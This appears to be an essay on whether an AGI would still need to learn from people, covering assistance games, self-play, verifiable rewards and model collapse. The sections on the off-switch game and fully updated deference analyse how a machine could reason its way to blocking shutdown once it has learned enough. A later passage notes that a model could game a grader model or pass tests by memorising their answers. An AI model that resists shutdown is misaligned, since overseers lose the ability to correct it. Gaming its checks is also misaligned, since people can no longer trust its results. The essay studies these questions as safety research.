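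People can lower the AI's score even while correcting some of its mistakes. For instance, if they changed its answer on ten reviews out of a hundred, and were right about three of the changes and wrong about seven, accuracy would fall from 73% to 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper from February 2026, distinguishes the value AI advice would have for someone who used it perfectly from the value people get when they misread it or give it the wrong weight. People can also count the same evidence twice. A doctor who suspects a bleed because of a blood test may feel surer when the AI agrees, even though the AI is relying on the same test.

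In more than 95% of the systems behind the figure of −0.54, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An AGI, which would be the stronger partner at almost everything, could instead ask a nurse for her opinion, make the decision itself, and weight her flag by how accurate her past flags had been, giving it no weight if necessary. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often gives a better result than either alone. Vaccaro's result is therefore a good reason to leave the final decision to the stronger judge, but it gives an AGI little reason to stop consulting people.

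The tasks matter too. The people judging hotel reviews had the same text as the AI, so they had no obvious private information to contribute. The bird-watchers also had no more information than the AI, a model from several years ago. They were just better at recognising birds, and an AGI would have closed that gap. In an online experiment that looked at information directly, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI model whose predictions contained more of the information their own decisions had missed.

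Berger and colleagues also think the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues drew on included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its answers and people got this feedback, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone ($g = 0.30$, though the data are also compatible with no effect). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse ($g = -0.31$). None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, a nurse who never hears what happens to her patients can hardly learn which of her hunches to report.

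### Finding the person who knows

A system that needs private information has to work out who has it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent to do this inside a company, in order to document a data table that nobody had described properly. The agent started with the table's name, its column names and a chart of who reported to whom.

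The agent began with junior staff to avoid bothering their managers. After each reply, it rewrote its description of the table, scored the new version out of ten and listed what was missing. It used those gaps to form the next question and decided whether to ask the same employee or another one. If someone said that a colleague in finance might know about a column, the agent put that colleague at the top of its list of people to ask. Because it followed these referrals, it did not have to ask everybody.

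Zuin and colleagues tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. In each company, one employee knew everything about the table, and facts had spread from that person to others roughly as a disease spreads. The agent needed about nine conversations on average in the smallest companies and 36 in the largest. In companies with 200 employees, it spoke to the fully informed person only 14% of the time, so it usually had to piece the description together from people who each knew part of it. Knowledge in these companies was scattered and incomplete, much as Hayek described, but the agent was able to collect it.

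The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of the simulations, but this only means that its final description mentioned every column, and it had known the column names from the start. A language model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence. The agent lowered its own average score from 7.4 to 6.7 when it could see the original.

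The employees were also language models, all GPT-4o mini, and each had been given its information in writing. The knowledge was therefore already in words, despite what the paper's title implies. A real employee may have forgotten why a column exists, or never noticed that she treats blank entries as zeros. She also has other work to do, and might be less patient with the agent's fifth question. Zuin and colleagues report that their company, Kunumi, has begun using the agent with real staff and that the early results are encouraging, but they give no figures.

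The simulations show that even a small, inexpensive model can search sensibly for scattered facts when the people it asks are willing to help. An AGI would ask better questions and could speak to all 200 employees at once, but making them want to answer would be harder.

### Why people may not tell

Hayek's shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are half empty, so he would be foolish to give that knowledge away. An employee who explains everything she does may make herself easier to replace. A foreman may hide that his team could work faster because he expects management to raise the target once it finds out. People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to money. A patient, for example, may not say how much he drinks because he is embarrassed.

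People can also distort what they report without lying outright. Suppose a nurse's flag moves a patient up the queue, and she starts to flag people who have waited too long or look frightened. If she flags 60 of the ill patients and 540 of the well ones, 10% of the flagged patients are ill, the same share as among all patients. Her flags then no longer help identify who is ill, even though she knows as much about her patients as before.

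An AGI could partly get around this by comparing an answer with other records, questioning several people separately, and tracking whose answers turned out to be right. In Cooper and colleagues' method, the model judges how reliable an answer is and adjusts its confidence. The AGI could also pay for accurate answers. Payment works well for facts that will come to light anyway, such as whether a delivery will arrive on Friday, because the AGI can check the answer before it pays. It works badly for facts that nobody can check, because it mainly rewards people for giving an answer, whether or not the answer is accurate.

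A very capable system might not need the foreman to be honest. If it could see the workshop's electricity use and when finished parts left the building, it could probably estimate how much faster the team could go. People who conceal things from such a system would often lead it to watch them instead of asking, and they might like that less. But if the only witness to an unrecorded laboratory accident keeps quiet, the system may have no reason to ask about it.

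## What people want, and their authority over it

Often only the person herself knows what she wants, just as only the porter knew about the stuck lift. But unlike the fault in the lift, a preference may not exist until somebody asks about it, and guessing it correctly may not entitle anyone to act on it. A system that had read everything ever written about people would know that most patients want to live and that most diners dislike cold soup, but it might still have to ask a particular patient or diner what they want.

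### A machine that has to find out its goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values. She knows what she values, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility. The robot's aim is always to do well by her, so if it sees her make coffee every morning, it should conclude that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

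Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would infer only that she preferred paperclips, and would make 90 more. The total value would be 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this to mean that she has little preference between them, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She loses 0.04 on her own work but gains about 3 in total value.

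The robot learns more from a person who is trying to inform it than from one who is just doing her work, which counts against the view that watching is enough. But the advantage is large here because the robot sees only one action. If it watched her for a year, it could probably work out her preference without a lesson. The example is also tiny, and researchers have since moved to bigger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used one with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with about ten or fewer in earlier work.

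### What it is worth to let her decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea to ask when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

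Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows the value, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

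$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\},$$

the smaller of the expected benefit and the expected harm. Here that is the smaller of 6 and 8. The gain is never negative if she chooses rationally, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Now suppose the robot has learned more about her and puts the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the gain from waiting has fallen from 6 to 0.2. If interrupting her reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.2, the robot should act at once.

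The calculation also assumes that she never makes a mistake. If she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 4.6 in the first case, far better than 0. In the second case it is worth about 8.9, which is less than acting at once. The uncertain robot should defer to her unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, but the well-informed one should defer only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. As a machine gets better at knowing what people want, the same reasoning applies to more and more adults.

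### When the machine has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objects to relying on a machine's uncertainty about its goal, because the machine gains less from deferring to people as it learns more about what they want. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. As *updated deference* explains, a machine that is unsure of its goal has a better option than letting people switch it off. It can stay on, learn what it needs by observing them, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist being switched off now.

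In the first example, the robot could block the switch, find out from other evidence whether the action is worth +10 or −20, and then choose. This is also worth 6, or more if the robot expects to do the job better than people would. The off-switch paper acknowledges this gap. In its game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

If the robot learns her true preference, she gets what she wants either way. The danger is that it finishes learning and is still wrong about what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. People might hope this doubt would make it let them take over, since they would get the colour right, but it asks them, is told "red", and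 carries on with red paperclips.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine believe it can't learn its goal from how people behave. But then it would learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch, and would have no reason to stop.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, replied that the objection misunderstands the proposal. The machine would start with a weak estimate of what people want and revise it gradually. While it still had something to learn, it would act cautiously and ask permission. He thought it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one.

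Some arithmetic supports him on this. Suppose the machine starts by giving the true theory a one-in-a-million chance, and each observation is ten times as likely under that theory as under its rival. The odds are even after six observations and a thousand to one in its favor after nine. But if the machine starts by giving the theory a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can now write to lead the machine to conclusions far from what they value. A man who buys cigarettes every day may enjoy smoking or badly want to stop, and his purchases look the same either way. A machine whose rule is that people buy what they want becomes more confident with every packet that he wants to smoke. Asking him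 helps only if the rule gives his words enough weight against his purchases, and somebody has to choose that weight. Russell's gradual revision doesn't correct this error, because the machine uses the faulty rule to interpret all its evidence.

Russell also argued that if the machine had a goal that gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be better off than they could make themselves. That is hard to dispute, but it assumes that the error has small effects. A description of human wishes that omits only our dislike of being watched might still lead to a miserable world.

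According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men mainly disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. They are closer on whether it would learn from people. Both expect it to do so at first, but they disagree about what it does afterwards. The machine may also never finish learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which what the person wants can differ from one round to the next, as what someone wants for lunch can differ from day to day. Unless the machine can predict each new wish, it becomes uncertain again about what the person wants, and so has a reason to defer again.

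### Predicting a named person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model can reproduce the survey answers of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and did so again two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received different material about each person and tried to reproduce their first set of answers.

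| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting answers from facts such as a person's age and race was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. The interview added nine points. It contained the answer to about one question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with it. For about four in ten, it gave the model something to reason from. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. The model still matched 67.1% of answers with only a random fifth of the transcript, so a modest amount of talk provided much of the benefit.

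The first version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Scores calculated this way sound more impressive than they are, since giving everybody the most common answer in the revised study would score 75%.

What participants said about themselves in the interviews did not help predict their choices in games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographics and 0.21 for those based on participants' own earlier choices.

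Results are also worse on unfamiliar topics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In earlier tests reported in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), such twins matched people's answers 87% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. Peng and colleagues brought the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a piece of misinformation.

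They scored each prediction by its closeness to the real answer, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, predictions from demographics alone 0.746, and random answers 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how much they would like hiring algorithms, but the average correlation with the real answers was only 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues found the reverse with Opus 5.5 when it had both interviews and surveys. The difference may be due to a better model, or to questions closer to what people had already talked about.

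*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) isolates the stable part of an answer that is peculiar to one person on one question. The person's own earlier answer to the question recovered 58% of it, while GPT-4.1-mini, which had not seen that answer, recovered 10%. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and an AGI should do much better. But for now, asking someone once is a far better way to learn what is unusual about their view on a subject than inferring it from other things they have said.

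An AGI could predict a person's answer to a question more reliably than the person would repeat it. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Her answers on two different days agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a system that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. An AGI would probably have learned to predict her answers from things she had told it. In Park's study, predictions improved because people answered questions, which is teaching under the definition used here, though a diary or ten years of messages might have worked as well.

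### Tastes that nobody has put into words

People can also want things they struggle to describe, such as elegance in a proof. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what people like cannot be described. They gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. These were ordinary decisions by editors choosing stories, reviewers accepting papers and readers voting on jokes, and none were made for the study.

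For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers built three predictors. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether a proof skips steps, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, so it could pick up preferences nobody had stated. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept searching for criteria until new ones hardly helped, and estimated how much the criteria they had missed could add.

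They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a text that people had favoured above one they hadn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On votes for stories in a Reddit writing forum, eight criteria scored 0.607 and 144 scored 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would never raise the score above 0.668. The trained model scored 0.79. Its score fell towards 0.73 as they discounted features that predicted votes without reflecting quality, but it stayed well above the scores for the criteria.

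In creative writing and peer review, written criteria missed between 34% and 39% of the preference that the trained model could predict. The share missed reached 26% on some tasks in mathematics and 28% in coding. Stated criteria captured about 85% of what could be predicted about votes on Reddit jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Readers' votes were harder to capture in words than editors' and judges' selections, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging.

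Spangher and colleagues found that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. Whatever it is, a fairly small model learned it from people's choices without anyone explaining them. This is good evidence that a system can learn shared tastes by watching what people choose, which may even work better than asking them to state their standards. It isn't evidence about a particular reader, because the method can't separate one person's private taste from random noise. A system would also need people to keep making choices, since a model trained on last decade's favourite stories would miss a change in fashion.

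### Preferences that form when someone asks

All these tests assume that people already have a preference for the system to find, but people sometimes seem to form one while answering. In what psychologists call the compromise effect, shoppers become more likely to choose a mid-priced camera when the shop also displays a more expensive one. A shopper who had never thought about cameras may have had no preference between the two cheaper models until she saw all three.

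*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) suggests how unsettled people's preferences can be. Participants faced the same dilemma in two forms, for instance as a choice and then as a rating, and took the same side on only about a third of the pairs. Some pairs also changed the kind of reward at stake, which could be a sensible reason to answer differently. Even so, a model given their interviews predicted that they would take the same side on 48% of the pairs.

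The best argument that an AGI wouldn't have to ask people what they want, even if preferences form in this way, is that it could predict how those preferences will form. An AGI that knew a woman well could work out that one wording would lead her to choose burial and another cremation, and what she would say after hearing both and sleeping on it. Asking her would then teach it nothing. Present systems are a long way from this, and in a new test of the compromise effect, Peng's twins didn't show the effect at all. But there is no obvious reason why an AGI couldn't make such predictions.

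The reply succeeds as a point about information, but it doesn't settle which prediction the system should act on. If the two wordings lead to different answers and she has not yet considered either, choosing the wording partly makes the decision for her. Somebody has to choose the words in a real conversation too, but there she can object to them or ask for an option that nobody had offered. Afterwards she has a preference of her own, which she can explain to her daughter. Even if the system could foresee all of this, it would have only a forecast of a preference that doesn't exist yet.

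### Consent

A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation doesn't yet have her consent. Her consent is an act that changes what the surgeon is allowed to do. The off-switch game leaves this out, because the person's decision has value in the game only through the outcome it leads to.

Someone who thinks prediction is enough could argue that outcomes are what matter. We ask people for consent because they usually know best what they want, so if a system knew better, asking would be a formality. Doctors already operate on unconscious patients in emergencies on the assumption that they would agree, and relatives may speak for patients who can't decide. On this view, if a system predicted a patient's wishes more accurately than her husband could, its prediction should carry as much weight as his.

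When a patient is unconscious, it seems right to act on a prediction of what she would want. Doctors do this because she can't answer, and they stop when she wakes up. If accuracy justified the practice, they could continue, because the prediction is no less accurate once she is awake. Relying on predictions would also lead to some unwanted operations. If a system's predictions of consent were right 99% of the time, 100 of every 10,000 operations would be on people who would have refused. Better prediction can reduce that number, but a patient whose wishes were predicted correctly could still complain that nobody had asked her.

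The need for consent is a strong reason for an AGI to ask people things, but it is only weak evidence that the AGI has much to learn from their answers. If the AGI is already certain that a person will agree, her "yes" gives it no new information about what she wants. It learns only that she has agreed, which wasn't true until she said so.

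## Learning without human teachers

A system can learn which chess moves win by trying them, without being told. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score that shows how well each attempt did. In self-play, a system practises against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. If an AGI could learn everything in these ways, it could fill the gaps in the written record without human teachers.

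### Go with human games and without them

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Its developers first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through reinforcement learning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned from no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how it improved. A network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The program uses these guesses to guide a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then brings the network's choices closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games.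 The improved network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from in the next round.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as Lee's match.

That score makes human games look more harmful than they were, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues credit two changes in the design with about 600 rating points each, and a lead of 200 points is enough to win three games in four. They also compared AlphaGo Zero with programs of the same design. One that learned to predict human moves was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat another program, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. Master used the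 same learning method but had started from human games and relied on some features that its developers had written by hand. Human games may therefore not explain the whole difference, but AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need them.

AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was surprisingly slow to understand ladders, a chase across the board that human players learn very early. A teacher could have explained ladders in a few minutes, but the program learned them without one. Self-play was less useful for learning about people. A network trained on human games was better at predicting which moves professionals would play and which of them would win.

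AlphaGo Zero could learn alone because Go has known rules, a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every finished game has a clear result. DeepMind supplied the rules and chose a scoring system that always gives a definite score, because the usual human systems don't if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. An AGI could learn the rules of Go by reading, but it couldn't simulate a hospital ward that exactly from any set of written rules.

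### Why StarCraft needed human games

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time, also has fixed rules, runs on a computer and produces a winner. Yet AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, relied on records of human games. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game and can't see everything the opponent does.

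In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. Trial and error therefore leads it back to ground units, even if skilful use of aircraft would win more games. If a new strategy requires 20 unfamiliar choices in a row, and the program makes each of them by chance one time in ten, it will find the strategy about once in $10^{20}$ games. At a billion games a day, that would take more than 250 million years.

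AlphaStar avoided this search by first learning to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it lost points for departing from the play it had learned this way and sometimes gained points for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and 44 days of further training raised that to 99.8%.

Vinyals and colleagues call the human data "critical" to this performance, based on tests that varied how AlphaStar used it. They ran the tests on one map with limited training, so the results show only what this particular method needed. An AGI might decide to practise with aircraft because it had read about air power or noticed that it had never tried them.

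The people in the recorded games were also trying to win, not to teach a program, so under the definition used here, AlphaStar learned by watching. Its dependence on human games is a good reason to doubt that self-play is always enough, but it doesn't show that a system needs anyone to explain things to it.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who worked on all these programs, and Richard Sutton both want systems to learn mainly from their own experience. In his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods that build in human insight, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* recounts.

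*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) argued that human data would soon stop producing much progress in mathematics, coding and science. Developers had used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, and existing text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A system that learns from people's scores of its answers also can't learn a strategy that those people fail to appreciate. And a system that imitates people can inherit their mistakes. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing ideas against the world.

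Silver and Sutton propose systems that learn continuously for months or years and are scored on real-world outcomes. For example, a system helping someone learn Spanish could use her exam results, and one helping her get fit could use her heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

Silver and Sutton's proposal reduces the need for expert judges, but it still depends on people to report what only they experienced. For example, the person who ate a cake would report whether it was tasty, instead of an expert judging the recipe in advance. Telling the system that the cake was dry is a small act of teaching under the definition used here. Users could also say how satisfied they were, so that the system could correct its choice of measurements. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning.

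One objection is that a measurement can fail to match what the person wants. A system that scores itself by a man's daily steps might encourage him to keep walking on an injured knee. Silver and Sutton reply that the system could notice his distress and change how it scores itself, though they don't promise that this would always work. It should work for a sore knee, which he can report the next day, but much less well for a diet whose harm appears after twenty years.

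There is also little evidence that the method will transfer from games to everyday life. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems excelled at closed problems with precise scores but didn't progress to open-ended ones. They think systems that can use computers and reason about difficult problems can now do so. They may be right, but success at Go is weak evidence for this, because Go has the exact score that most everyday work lacks.

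Starting from human text also doesn't necessarily limit a system to what people know. Language models have proved theorems that no person had proved. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe such models can go a long way. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation alone won't be enough, but it is a stronger objection to building a system without any human text.

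### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to attempt that at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and was valued at $5 billion. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Silver wants a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

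In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia describes the planned system as a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes further than Silver and Sutton's essay, in which one of the main examples of success is a mathematics system that started from human proofs.

Sequoia also writes that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, its builders will have to decide how objects fall and which problems the learner meets. They will draw on what people already know to make those decisions, so the system could learn from human knowledge without reading any of it.

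Ineffable does not appear to have published any results by late 2026. Its announcements have been about resources, such as the agreement to use Google's computers described in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it confirmed six senior hires, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar and so know how much that system depended on human games. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) points out that Silver raised the money without an established commercial product, so the investment shows that investors trust his record but isn't evidence that the method works.

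Even if the superlearner succeeded, it would have started with no human knowledge, so it would have far more to learn from people than an AGI that had absorbed the written record, at least if it were to deal with them. It might rediscover gravity by dropping things, but it would still have to hear or read the Kalamang word for fish.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a program can often check whether an attempt has succeeded. Researchers call a training score based on such a check a verifiable reward. A model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program can run tests on code or check mathematical proofs written in Lean.

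DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train a language model, R1-Zero, without first showing it step-by-step solutions written by people. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's remark that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". But R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text. So did the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on coding problems it generated itself.

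This matters because a model learns from such rewards only if some of its attempts succeed. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model will solve about 81% of the problems at least once. If the chance is one in a thousand, it will solve fewer than 2% of them and learn almost nothing from the rest. Text written by people can raise the initial chance from nearly zero to a level where the model can learn from its own attempts. After that, it may need no further human help with that kind of problem.

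In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto en IA avisa* (2026) reports that Alpöge published code for checking the result, but at the end of November the claim had not been independently confirmed.

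Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, concluded that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. El Español objects that even a confirmed proof wouldn't show that Claude could do independent research in every field. The objection is sound because a proof in the right form is unusually easy to check. There is no equivalent test for a new way of teaching children to read, and it may take years to find out how well they read as adults.

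Software tests also have limits. A program that is supposed to sort lists could pass five tests by storing the five expected answers. More tests would catch this, but somebody still has to decide what the program is for. If a school wants software to assign pupils to classes, tests can confirm that no class has more than 30 pupils, but they won't check that two particular children are kept apart unless someone who knows about this requirement mentions it.

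Developers can use a second model to mark work that a program can't check, such as an essay. But that model will have learned its standards largely from people, and it may overrate the same things as the model it is marking. The model being trained could then learn to get higher marks without writing better essays.

### Training on one's own output

A system that learns without people has to learn partly from its own output, which can make it worse. A model's text reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. A model trained on that text has fewer examples of the rare patterns to learn from, and produces fewer still. Researchers call this decline over several generations model collapse.

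This happens even if nobody makes a mistake, as a simple case shows. Suppose the original data are people's heights, and each model is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a variance. Each generation draws 100 heights from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable.

This method sets the variance to the average squared distance between the heights and their own mean. The sample's own mean is always at least as close to the sampled heights, on this measure, as the true mean is. The estimated variance is therefore slightly too small on average:

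$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{99}{100}\,\sigma^2.$$

The expected variance falls by 1% in each generation, so after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its original value. Most runs end up lower than that, with the typical run at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average.

Unusual heights disappear fastest. Initially, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean stays the same and the variance falls to 37% of its original value, heights that extreme occur about once in 1.4 million. A language model would similarly lose facts recorded in only one parish history, or phrases that only a few writers use.

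Keeping the original data prevents most of this. If each generation in the example trains on the original 100 heights as well as 100 new ones, the expected variance levels off at more than 99% of the original sample's variance. A developer can do the same by keeping a copy of the text that people wrote before models became common. The copy preserves old knowledge but contains nothing newer, so a developer who wants current human writing still has to separate it from machine-written text.

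Checking the output can do more, because a check can supply information the model didn't have. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving. It could do so because the rules of Go determined who won each game, rather than the network's own estimate. DeepMind also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network had to win more than 55% of those games before DeepMind used it to produce more training games.

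But a check can reject only what the model produces. If a mathematics model has stopped trying an unusual kind of argument, a proof checker can't get it to try that argument again. AlphaGo Zero added some randomness to its choices, so that it might try any move. This works when a position has at most a few hundred legal moves, but not when there are $10^{26}$ possible actions. That is one reason AlphaStar's developers kept using human games to preserve a variety of strategies throughout training.

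An AGI could presumably find better ways to search for ideas than choosing at random. So model collapse is a serious risk in careless training, but it doesn't show that an AGI would always need new human data. Whether an AGI can learn without people depends on whether it has another way to detect its mistakes.

### What a weak player can show a strong one

People may be able to help a system find its mistakes even when the system is much better than they are. AlphaStar's training shows how this could work, although all the players in that training were programs.

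In self-play, a program that practises only against its latest version can keep changing strategy without getting better. This is because one strategy may beat another, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock paper scissors. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included its earlier versions and programs called exploiters. Some exploiters played only against the current main programs, to find their weaknesses.

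An exploiter could use one trick that would fail against most opponents, provided that it worked against the program it was trying to beat. The main program then practised against it until the trick stopped working. The exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main programs had become harder to exploit.

A person could play the same role. Suppose she loses 999 games out of 1,000 to a much stronger system, but wins the last one with a trap that works every time she repeats it. The system would learn more from that game than from the other 999, even if she didn't understand why the trap worked.

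DeepMind needed no human testers to do this, and an AGI could train its own exploiters, running far more of them than there are skilled human testers. But programs with the same design and training may share a blind spot that someone who thinks differently might notice. How often that would happen with an AGI is unknown. People would probably find fewer weaknesses as the AGI's own tests improved, but no one could be certain that the last one had been found.

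AlphaStar's high ranking does little to settle this. It played anonymously, so its opponents couldn't easily study it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the matches didn't directly measure how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

In games, people now often learn from AI. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, discovered new strategies that changed how people play both. Lisa Schut and colleagues have also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

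A system that teaches people still has to learn something from them. If a grandmaster says that a recommended move looks wrong because it leaves his king exposed, he may be telling the system nothing new about chess, but he is showing it what he has misunderstood, which it needs to know to choose a better explanation. It might sometimes work this out from his moves, though asking him would usually be quicker.

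### Where trying costs more than asking

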